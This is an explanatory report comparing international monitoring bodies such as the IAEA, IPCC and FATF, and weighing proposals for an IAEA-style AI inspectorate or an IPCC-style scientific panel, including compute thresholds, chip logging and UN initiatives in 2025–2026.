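# International Monitoring Bodies and What Their Record Implies for AI Oversight

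## What an international monitoring body does

An international monitoring body is an organisation that gathers or reviews information on whether states or companies keep their commitments, and reports its findings. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has done comparable work for chemical weapons since 1997. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, examines how well governments fight money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, governments report every year what they produce and trade, and a small committee of other governments looks into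 cases where a government falls short.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, summarises climate research and does not judge anyone's compliance, so strictly it is not a monitoring body, though it is usually listed as one. It still has to be compared with the others because many people who want a global body for AI want something like the IPCC.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a volume of specialists' chapters on several of these organisations, opens with the conclusion that asking which functions AI governance needs is more useful than asking which institution it should copy. Microsoft has an interest in the matter, since it sells AI and would be subject to the resulting rules, but its conclusion seems right. The IAEA promotes nuclear power and sets safety standards as well as carrying out inspections, so two people who both favour "an IAEA for AI"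 may want quite different things.

### The steps of monitoring

Most monitoring begins with a government declaring to the body what it has, such as the amount of its enriched uranium, the chemical plants on its territory, or its tonnes of a refrigerant. Declarations are easy to collect and to falsify, but they put the government on record. If someone later finds an undeclared plant, the omission is itself a breach, whatever the plant was for.

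Inspecting bodies such as the IAEA and the OPCW send their own people to look. Inspection is the main way to verify a party's statements, which means checking them against evidence the party does not control, such as samples, seals, cameras and satellite images. FATF assessors also visit the country they are examining, but they interview officials and bankers and read files, and they have no right to search.

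Review is a less demanding method, in which experts or other governments read a party's own report, ask questions about it and say where it falls short. In the FATF's mutual evaluations, for example, experts from other countries examine one country's laws and practice and publish ratings. Review works well when reports are late, incomplete or implausible. It is much weaker when a government lies competently, because the reviewers mostly see what the government chose to show them.

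Scientific assessment synthesizes existing research for policymakers without judging any party's compliance, though it can feed into monitoring. The ozone treaty has its own assessment panels, and governments have drawn on their findings when deciding which chemicals to phase out and how fast.

Monitoring bodies differ in how much they publish. The IPCC publishes its reports in full. The FATF publishes its ratings and a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, which banks consult when deciding whom to deal with. The IAEA keeps most of what it learns about individual countries confidential, and many governments would be slower to let inspectors in if it did not.

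Detecting a problem is separate from declaring a violation. IAEA inspectors report facts to the agency's Board of Governors, which is made up of governments. Only the Board can make a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that a country has broken its obligations. Diplomats make that decision, and they have allies and interests. The Board may then refer the finding to a body with power to act, usually the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The IAEA itself can do little more than withhold technical help and suspend a member's privileges.

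The five organisations combine these steps in very different ways.

| | IAEA | OPCW | IPCC | FATF | Ozone treaty bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Collects declarations** | Yes, of nuclear material and sites | Yes, of chemical weapons and relevant industry | No | Partly, through questionnaires before an evaluation | Yes, yearly figures on production and trade |
| **Inspects** | Yes | Yes | No | Visits and interviews only | No |
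| **Reviews reports** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by mutual evaluation | Yes |
| **Assesses science** | Not as part of safeguards | Has an advisory board | Yes, its whole task | No | Yes, through standing panels |
| **Publishes** | Yearly conclusions; most country detail stays confidential | In part; many declarations stay confidential | In full | Ratings, reports and lists | Country data and committee reports |
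| **Finds violations** | Yes, by its Board | Yes, by its Council or Conference | No | Rates shortcomings against its own standards, which are not a treaty | Yes, by the meeting of all parties |
| **Refers them** | To the Security Council and General Assembly | To the same bodies, in grave cases | No | No; asks governments to act directly | No; the parties decide on help, warnings or suspension |
| **Who governs it** | 35-country Board and a conference of all members | 41-country Executive Council and a conference of all parties | All 195 member governments | Its member governments, by consensus | All parties, with a 10-country committee on compliance |
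| **Whom it reviews** | States | States | Only research | States, including how they supervise banks | States |

None of the five bodies reviews companies in their own right. OPCW inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants and IAEA inspectors visit commercial reactors, but the government made the commitment and is answerable for a breach. The most capable AI models come mainly from companies, so a body built on the existing pattern would reach developers only through the governments that host them. A body that dealt with developers directly would have no precedent among these five.

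### Expertise, legitimacy and enforcement

Three qualities determine how much a monitoring body can do, and they tend to conflict. Technical expertise means having people who understand what they are monitoring and whose judgement other specialists respect. Political legitimacy means that governments and their publics accept the body's right to judge, usually because they had some say in how it works. Enforcement power means being able to impose consequences for a breach, or to get others to impose them.

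The need for expertise conflicts with the need for legitimacy when knowledge is concentrated in a few places, as it is in AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites UN figures that give the United States about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An organisation that hired on technical merit alone would probably draw much of its staff from two countries and a handful of firms. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution behind the UN's new scientific panel on AI, prevents this by allowing no more than two of the panel's 40 members to share a nationality or an affiliation. That rule makes the panel more acceptable to the rest of the world, but may leave it knowing less about what happens inside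 the leading laboratories.

Enforcement can weaken a monitoring body's legitimacy. The FATF has about 40 members, but it and its regional partners evaluate some 200 countries and territories, so most of the places it could list have no vote of their own on the lists. Being listed hurts because the large financial centres are FATF members. The Security Council has far more legal power, but each of its five permanent members can veto sanctions. The United States and China are both permanent members, so a referral system for AI that ended at the Council could not punish the two countries that produce most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

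Enforcement can also damage a monitoring body's expertise. When a technical finding leads to a penalty, governments have a reason to dispute the finding and to care who writes it. An organisation that cannot impose penalties avoids much of that pressure, but it relies on others to act on what it publishes.

### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Until recently, mostly specialists discussed these questions. In 2017, three leaders raised AI at the UN General Assembly's annual gathering. In 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

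The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, is the UN's standing forum on the subject. Governments, companies, academics and civil society meet once a year for up to two days to discuss cooperation and share lessons, and two co-chairs write a summary. The Dialogue does not cover military AI. It performs none of the steps of monitoring, since it collects no declarations and has no procedure for finding that anyone has broken a commitment. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that officials described it beforehand as a complement to existing initiatives, and GDN Online reported that nobody intended it to produce a treaty.

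The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more than the mandate offers in his opening speech. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", but he did not say which organisation would do the verifying. He pointed to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies people trust because somebody held their makers to account.

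Six months of consultations before the meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, which means helping countries that lack the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. The United States took part at working level, with a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

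The co-chairs' summary reflects that balance. An extract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need to cooperate because no government or company can govern AI alone. A monitoring body is not among them. On cooperation, the co-chairs credit the UN with a distinctive role as a convener, which is a much smaller role than that of a judge. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate yet to meet after that.

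### The Bridgetown call

On 23 November 2026 Barbados and the UN hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, the Barbadian capital. There Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", in the words that The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) carried from the news agency AFP. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of the UN's own news report, gives the contents:

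- safety measures that all countries share
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- a basic level of transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models
- support for every country to put the rest into practice

Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

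Much of this corresponds to the early steps of monitoring. Transparency requirements could become declarations, and independent evaluation could become inspection or testing. The later steps are missing, as nothing on the list specifies who would decide that a company or a government had broken the rules, or what would happen next. The timetable is also loose. Guterres asked states to develop the framework within a year, but the call he announced to reporters at the close was to "begin discussions" on one, which states could do without ever finishing it.

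The framework has no agreed text yet, and no government has adopted it. The Express Tribune's report describes international regulation of AI as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Specialists convened by the Brookings Institution in July were only a little more hopeful. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, participants doubted that the General Assembly would produce much of substance unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific issues. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

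Guterres's case for the UN rests on legitimacy. He argued at Bridgetown that it is the only body that represents the whole world, and said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. That would be about two-thirds of the delegations CADE counted. This is a good argument for holding the talks at the UN, but weaker evidence that the UN could evaluate a frontier model or make a developer withdraw one.

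Other speakers at the summit proposed enforcement by buyers, which would not need the Security Council. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted that written into the terms of sale. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, before they can enter markets, as allAfrica reports.

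### Four views

There are four positions on what should come next. Some people want an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA, with a legal right to check what AI developers do and to report violations to a body that can punish them. Others want a scientific panel with no powers, because they think governments will not agree on rules until they agree on the facts, and will trust a panel more if it does not judge anyone. A third group prefers the FATF's method, in which countries would review one another's supervision of AI and those that fell short would risk losing access to markets. Others oppose any global monitoring body because they expect it to be slow, weak or captured by the powerful, and think national regulators and smaller groups of countries would do the job better.

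## The case for an AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" are usually thinking of the agency's inspections and related checks, which it calls safeguards. The proposals for AI follow the nuclear procedure quite closely, including its less obvious parts.

### How nuclear safeguards work

A government begins by signing a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive agreement, which covers all nuclear material in the country. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and their agreements cover only particular items. The five members the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) voluntarily offer some of their facilities for safeguards.

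Next the government makes its declaration. It lists its nuclear material and fills in a questionnaire on each facility's design, including the layout, the flow of material and the operator's accounting system. Under the rules in the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, a government must provide preliminary information about a new facility as soon as it decides to build one, so that inspectors can plan their checks before any nuclear material arrives.

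Material accounting resembles a financial audit. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the government's reports, count items, and weigh and sample some of them. They rarely test everything. For fresh reactor fuel, they might count every item but test only enough to have a 50% chance of finding a gross defect. At plants that handle powders and liquids, the accounts never balance exactly, because measurements have errors and material sticks in pipes. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". A government could hide a slow theft in it, so inspectors check the total over a whole accounting period as well as looking for sudden losses.

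Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspections. Without them, a government could borrow material from another site to fill a gap on inspection day, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. A broken seal is evidence that someone opened a container, and the cameras record what moved. Inspectors also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces for microscopic particles, which a laboratory can analyse to tell whether a plant has enriched uranium beyond the level its operator declared.

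Most IAEA inspections check material that a government has already declared. After Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA set out to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 its Board approved a model Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which countries report more of their nuclear activity, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and let inspectors visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice.

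Every year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each country. The best result is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. The IAEA can draw this conclusion only if the country has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and if it has found no sign of diversion, misuse of declared plants, or undeclared material. Countries without the protocol get a narrower conclusion about their declared material. The 2024 conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states was narrower still and covered material in "selected facilities", according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

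If the information from routine work is not enough, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection. Suspected breaches go to the Board of Governors, which makes a finding and may refer the case.

### The significant quantity

Inspectors cannot watch every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA had to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it needs to know. Its unit is the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), one significant quantity is 25 kg of the uranium-235 isotope. The IAEA also estimates how long a government would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

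| Starting material | One significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, in pure unirradiated compounds such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

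Iran's stockpile illustrates the unit. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) puts the stockpile at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which inspectors have not been able to verify since June 2025. If all of it is enriched to 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.60), or about 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. This is an upper limit, because some of the uranium may be less enriched. It is consistent with the warning by the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, that the stockpile could be enough for as many as 10 bombs.

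IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify highly enriched uranium every month. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) explained that the longer it cannot do so, the greater the risk that it can no longer give assurance that the material is still in peaceful use. A month is longer than the agency's own estimate of the time needed to turn highly enriched uranium into weapon parts, so a government with everything else ready could in theory finish between two visits. The agency therefore has to rely on seals and cameras between inspections. Safeguards are designed to warn other countries and do not physically stop a government from making a weapon.

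Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the significant quantity is also not the minimum needed for a bomb. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kg, while the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the bomb-maker, uses 4 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore considers it chronically underfunded already. The figure therefore determines much of the agency's workload, and member governments treat it as a political matter even though it looks purely technical. A threshold for AI would probably lead to the same arguments.

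### From the 2023 calls to detailed designs

The idea of copying this for AI became popular in 2023, when Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international oversight body similar to the IAEA. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts academics, companies, states, the Pope and Guterres among the early supporters, but concedes that none of them had a substantive proposal. Critics quickly objected that governments did not agree on the danger, that software, unlike uranium, is intangible, and that the IAEA had itself failed.

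Belfield answers three objections to an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. Testing frontier models will produce evidence about the danger, so the first steps don't have to wait for agreement. A finished model is just a file, but training one takes expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. By 2030 a single training run might need 5 gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Belfield also says that most assessments of the IAEA's record are favourable, though Iraq, North Korea and Syria all tested its ability to find hidden work.

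The reply about intangible software seems the best of the three. The reply about agreement has proved only partly right. Evidence and alarm have both grown since 2023, but governments still disagree about whether they need a new institution. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that most of those discussing an IAEA for AI also stress its limits. Many favour combining functions from several organisations over copying one.

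Belfield and Gomes describe most fully what an agency would do. Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024 and released it in July 2025. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wrote *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) and wants to keep open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) available to poorer countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also cites the NPT and the IAEA as models, but proposes a "pause button" that would prevent the most dangerous training runs altogether.

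### What an AI agency would want declared

Belfield starts with national law, which would require companies to tell their own government before they begin a training run above a set size. They would also report their security measures, their largest data centres, any very large cloud-computing jobs for foreign customers, and the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency would then turn the national rules into common standards and check that countries applied them. The suggested threshold for training runs is 10^26 computing operations, a level that several governments had adopted by 2024. Its role would be roughly that of the significant quantity for uranium, which lets inspectors ignore smaller amounts.

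Gomes would have the agency verify four things:

- the total computing power that went into training a model
- the type of model and its number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets)
- whether the developer completed safety tests before release, including attempts to make the model misbehave
- any limits the developer has declared on where and for what people may use it

This goes well beyond a nuclear declaration. An inspector who weighs uranium does not need to judge whether the operator's safety tests were adequate. The first item on the list is a quantity, like those in nuclear accounting, but governments would have to agree on standards before inspectors could assess the last two.

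Even the threshold quantity would be harder to fix for AI than for uranium. The IAEA has used 25 kg for highly enriched uranium since 1980, because the physics of a bomb has not changed. For AI, better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given ability, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any fixed threshold to go out of date soon. They suggest that an expert panel regularly test what models can do and use the results to decide how far to lower the threshold. Belfield admits that the case for all these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved a lot or if companies could spread training across many sites. Gomes gives an early example, the reasoning model R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek claimed that R1 rivalled the leading systems at a fraction of the cost, although US export controls had limited the company's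 access to chips.

### Who would inspect, and what would lead to a referral

Belfield's agency would grow in stages and begin without inspectors. National AI safety institutes would test new models and share their results, and governments would agree on common safeguards at the regular AI summits. The agency would start monitoring by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and whether those policies matched what independent testers found. It would then check the use of chips remotely. Auditors would enter data centres only in the last stage, to make sure nobody had tampered with the monitoring features on the chips. Belfield thinks five to ten companies would need this attention.

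The IAEA is a precedent for the gradual approach. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 countries now belong to the agency. But some of the early steps toward AI oversight are no longer in force, including a US executive order that Belfield partly relied on, which made developers report large training runs.

Gomes gives the routine work to the hardware. Chips would automatically produce signed logs of their use, and the agency would review these at set intervals, much as the IAEA examines a reactor's operating records. Regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN would do the checking and handle disputes, so that rich countries did not control the whole process. Closer scrutiny would follow if:

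- a data centre's computing patterns did not fit its declared work
- a credible outsider reported that someone was using a model in breach of the rules
- an operator failed to send its logs on time
- a training run passed the agreed size

None of these would count as a violation by itself. An operator found in breach would first have to fix the problem under closer monitoring. If the breach continued, the agency would suspend the operator's certification. Serious or repeated violations would go to "a multilateral enforcement body", which Gomes does not name. If it were the Security Council, the United States and China could veto enforcement. Governments could then jointly cut off exports or access to shared computing power, but Gomes accepts that the agency could not order them to. The IAEA cannot impose export controls either.

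The paper acknowledges that engineers cannot yet do all of this. Proving facts about a training run without revealing the model is still a research problem at this scale, and older chips without the necessary features will stay in use for years. An inspector today could therefore reliably check much less than the full list.

### What states would get in return

Countries accept nuclear inspection partly out of fear of one another and partly for what they get in return. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In exchange, the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accept safeguards. The IAEA's statute reflects this bargain by directing the agency to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" while ensuring, as far as it can, that its help does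 not serve any military purpose.

Belfield would give the AI agency the same double task. The agency would help countries with skills and computing infrastructure and set up joint projects for the public good. The larger reward would come through a separate Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced AI chips. A similar plan by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace", takes its name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The plan combines national regulation, wide sharing of benefits, and restrictions on supplies to countries that stay out.

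Gomes proposes something closer to development aid. Development banks and other donors would pay for pilot projects that use monitored chips in health services, schools and advice to farmers, and small countries would pool their technical staff. Chipmakers would get easier access to foreign markets if their products could show how buyers were using them. Gomes also cites Robinson's 2025 proposal for a "Grand Bargain", in which the United States and China would begin negotiating immediately and the UN would convene a first version of the agency by 2028.

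Chips look like a strong inducement. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A country refused by those companies has almost no other legal source. Smuggling weakens the inducement somewhat. According to Gomes, American prosecutors broke up a network in December 2025 that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Open-weight models weaken it too, because a country can download one and run it on ordinary hardware. And a government may not want chips that foreigners can monitor or switch off.

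The larger difficulty is that this bargain is aimed at countries that lack the technology. The United States does not need an international agency to give it access to American chips. China might value access, but it would have to accept the agency's certification to get something its main rival could still take away. For these two countries, the benefit would have to be knowing what the other is doing.

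### The calls of September 2026

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons became common around the UN's annual gathering of leaders in September 2026, but few speakers asked for inspectors. One example comes from an interview with Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat and former Ecuadorian trade minister, reported in AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Tonga had nominated her to succeed Guterres, and she was one of eight candidates at the time.

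According to the Lithuanian version of the interview, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), A-Baki warned that a third world war would involve AI as well as nuclear weapons, and said that work on regulating AI had to start now. She wanted the United States and China to agree on the technology's future and to cooperate instead of competing. In that account she did not propose an agency, a treaty or any right of inspection. She accepted that Security Council paralysis was a problem, but did not commit to seeking a change in which countries hold a veto. A month earlier, in Arab News' *Can Ivonne A-Baki restore trust in a UN where ‘nobody trusts anybody’?* (2026), she argued that the UN lacks trust and that more bureaucracy would not fix this. These articles give little reason to count her as a supporter of an IAEA for AI.

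Some speakers at the Security Council on 23 September came closer to calling for an inspectorate. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing them. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the world must regulate AI as it had the atom. Two months later, Guterres repeated his call at the Council for common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). An inspectorate would be one way to meet these requests for verification, but none of the three described one.

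The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected the idea at the September meeting. He said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure".

### Why rivals might accept inspection

The best argument for an inspectorate is that it could make governments more willing to keep to a limit on AI development, even if nobody is punished for breaking it. Suppose two governments would each prefer that both slow down and take more care, but each thinks the worst outcome is to slow down alone. Each will then hold back only if it believes the other is doing so. Promises do not help much, since a government that planned to cheat would make the same promise. An inspector whom both sides trust can change the decision by showing each government whether the other is keeping to the limit. For Belfield, the main purpose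 of monitoring is to reassure countries that cheats are not exploiting them. Al Ramiah and colleagues make a similar point about rules in general, that "enforcement without verification invites covert circumvention".

This can work with an imperfect inspector, as long as it finds cheating early enough for the other side to respond before the cheat gains a decisive lead. The IAEA schedules its visits on the same reasoning, checking material more often if a government could turn it into a bomb quickly. Belfield observes that the most capable AI models take months to train and occupy a large share of a company's computing power, so a monthly check of the biggest data centres might catch a forbidden run before it finished. But once the model exists, anyone with access can copy it far faster than an inspector can travel.

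But the argument assumes that both governments want to slow down if the other does. A government that expects to win the race, or thinks the danger is exaggerated, gains little from an inspector's reassurance. Kratsios's speech suggests that Washington held roughly this position in September. The early nuclear record is also discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because it thought the plan would lock in America's lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, conclude that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading further. They think a similar basis for agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers see some benefit in mutual restraint.

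The NPT did not subject the superpowers to the inspections it required of everyone else. In the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA checks only the facilities those states have offered, and it does not count their warheads. Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals through separate treaties and inspected each other. An AI agency that followed the IAEA's pattern closely would have full inspection rights in countries that cannot build frontier models and very limited rights in the United States and China, where assurance matters most. To do the job its supporters describe, it would need comprehensive agreements with both, which the IAEA has never had with any of the five nuclear-weapon states.

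## The case for a scientific panel without powers, and what the IPCC has achieved

Supporters of a scientific panel on AI think governments would agree to one much sooner than to an inspectorate. An inspectorate would need the United States and China to let foreigners into their data centres, while a panel would need them only to nominate some experts and comment on drafts. Supporters usually want to model the panel on the IPCC.

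### How an IPCC report is made

The scientists who write the IPCC's reports are unpaid, and the work is slow. The sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 authors and thousands of reviewers, according to *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025).

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where invited experts and users of IPCC reports draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. Some start bargaining at this point. *Governmental Approval* describes oil-producing countries opposing terms such as "fossil fuel" to draw attention away from the main causes of warming.

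Governments and accredited observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected committee for each part of the report chooses among them. The committee must aim for a range of scientific views and at least one author, normally two or more, from developing countries. The authors write a first draft, mostly from peer-reviewed work. Where a minority view has significant scientific support, they must set it out along with the arguments for it.

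Outside experts review the first draft. The authors revise it, and governments and experts then review the second draft, normally for at least eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who did not write it and who check that the authors deal with the comments. According to a guide from the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), these editors must also make sure that the text reflects genuine controversies. Once the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can look up why the authors rejected an objection.

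Governments "accept" the long chapters as a whole, meaning they consider them balanced but have not debated the wording. They "approve" the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, consulting the lead authors to make sure it still matches the chapters. These sessions can turn into long disputes over single words, but a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to deny it later in treaty talks. Once governments have approved the summary, authors may change the chapters only to match it, apart from minor edits, and they must list the changes in writing.

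### Why the IPCC may not prescribe policy

The IPCC was not neutral on policy at first. An IPCC foreword from the early 1990s records that one of its original working groups was to formulate "response strategies". Pearce and Mahony (2023) explain that this made several developing countries uneasy. Western scientists dominated climate research, and these countries feared that the West would use the panel to dictate climate policy. In 1990 governments set up a separate committee to negotiate a treaty, and the IPCC went back mainly to assessing the science.

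The IPCC's governing principles (2013) now require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy". Authors can compare the damage they expect at 1.5°C and at 2°C of warming, and work out what staying below each would take, but they cannot tell governments which limit to choose or which country should cut its emissions most. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, Ottmar Edenhofer, a former co-chair of the working group on reducing emissions, compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators.

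The distinction is hard to apply. The third assessment, in 2001, included a chart whose colours deepened as rising temperatures made various harms more likely. A reviewer for the US government thought this came too close to prescribing policy, because it implied that science could determine how much warming was dangerous. Other reviewers thought the chart showed danger starting at too high a temperature. A panel on AI would have the same trouble with any chart showing when a model's abilities become dangerous. Still, the rule's main value is probably that it lets governments with opposite policies belong to the same panel.

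### The case for a panel on AI

The best-known proposal came a few days before the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a body of experts to regularly evaluate what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what risks they pose. The panel would have stable funding and would not take on regulatory authority. The seven signatories included former Google head Eric Schmidt and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

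Suleyman, in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, argued that a panel that does no original research and makes no policy proposals avoids the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role. Such a panel would also give companies a trusted body to report to. Company reporting would be a large departure from the IPCC, whose authors work mainly from published research. An AI panel could not compel companies to disclose information, so it would depend on what they chose to tell it. Some of the signatories also had an interest in the proposal, since a panel without powers places little burden on an AI company. Amodei has since called for verification as well.

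Supporters of a panel make three main arguments. One is that governments must agree on facts before they can agree on rules. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues call shared scientific understanding "a necessary precondition for progress" on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though not a guarantee of it. This seems right if partial understanding is enough, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone in 1987, before scientists had confirmed what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica.

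Another argument is that governments will accept a panel more readily than inspectors. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a United Nations University working paper, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) point out that the IPCC's authority comes from its scientific process and that it needed no treaty. They expect a similar panel to be more acceptable to China and to developing countries. They also expect the United States to prefer its own regulators to international inspectors, at least at first. Events so far support this, since by the end of 2026 the UN had a scientific panel on AI and no inspectors. However, governments accept a panel more readily partly because they can ignore it.

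The remaining argument concerns what the UN can do. Hausenloy and Dennis cite research finding that only 2% of UN agendas between 1980 and 2015 concerned science and technology. When they wrote, a few dozen leading experts did most of the testing of advanced models, and there was no agreed standard for models to meet. They concluded that an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA was premature, and that any UN body for AI should rely on "moral authority, not technical proficiency". The shortage of testers has probably eased since, because about ten countries and the EU had committed to national AI safety institutes by mid-2024. But those institutes do not work for the UN.

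Hausenloy and Dennis therefore want the UN to concentrate on building norms. Their example is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which has held for decades mostly through diplomatic pressure. For AI, the UN would consult every region on which risks are acceptable, promote good practice in testing, and draft model laws. National governments would punish companies by blocking their services or imposing fines tied to their revenue, and the UN would help governments keep their penalties consistent. On the most ambitious timetable, this work would have led to a draft Universal Declaration on AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. The summit instead adopted a broader Global Digital Compact, which promised a scientific panel and a dialogue.

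The paper acknowledges several drawbacks of an IPCC for AI. Governments could dismiss or water down its findings, and companies rarely disclose much about their models. Experts disagree about how large the risks are, and work for the panel would leave the few who specialize in safety less time to help national regulators. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which proposes a similar Commission on Frontier AI, adds that there is little research on advanced AI to assess. Climate scientists already had long series of measurements and a well-understood physical mechanism before the IPCC existed.

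Slowness may be the worst difficulty. An IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, so an AI panel on the same schedule would describe models that companies had already replaced several times.

### Carnegie's two assessments

Pouget and colleagues try to solve the problem of speed by splitting the work. They started from an existing project, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The British government commissioned it at the 2023 summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led it. An interim version came out within about six months, very fast by the IPCC's standards, because it covered only the risks of general-purpose AI. Only about 30 countries took part, most of them rich, and Britain set the procedures alone and gave Bengio full editorial control.

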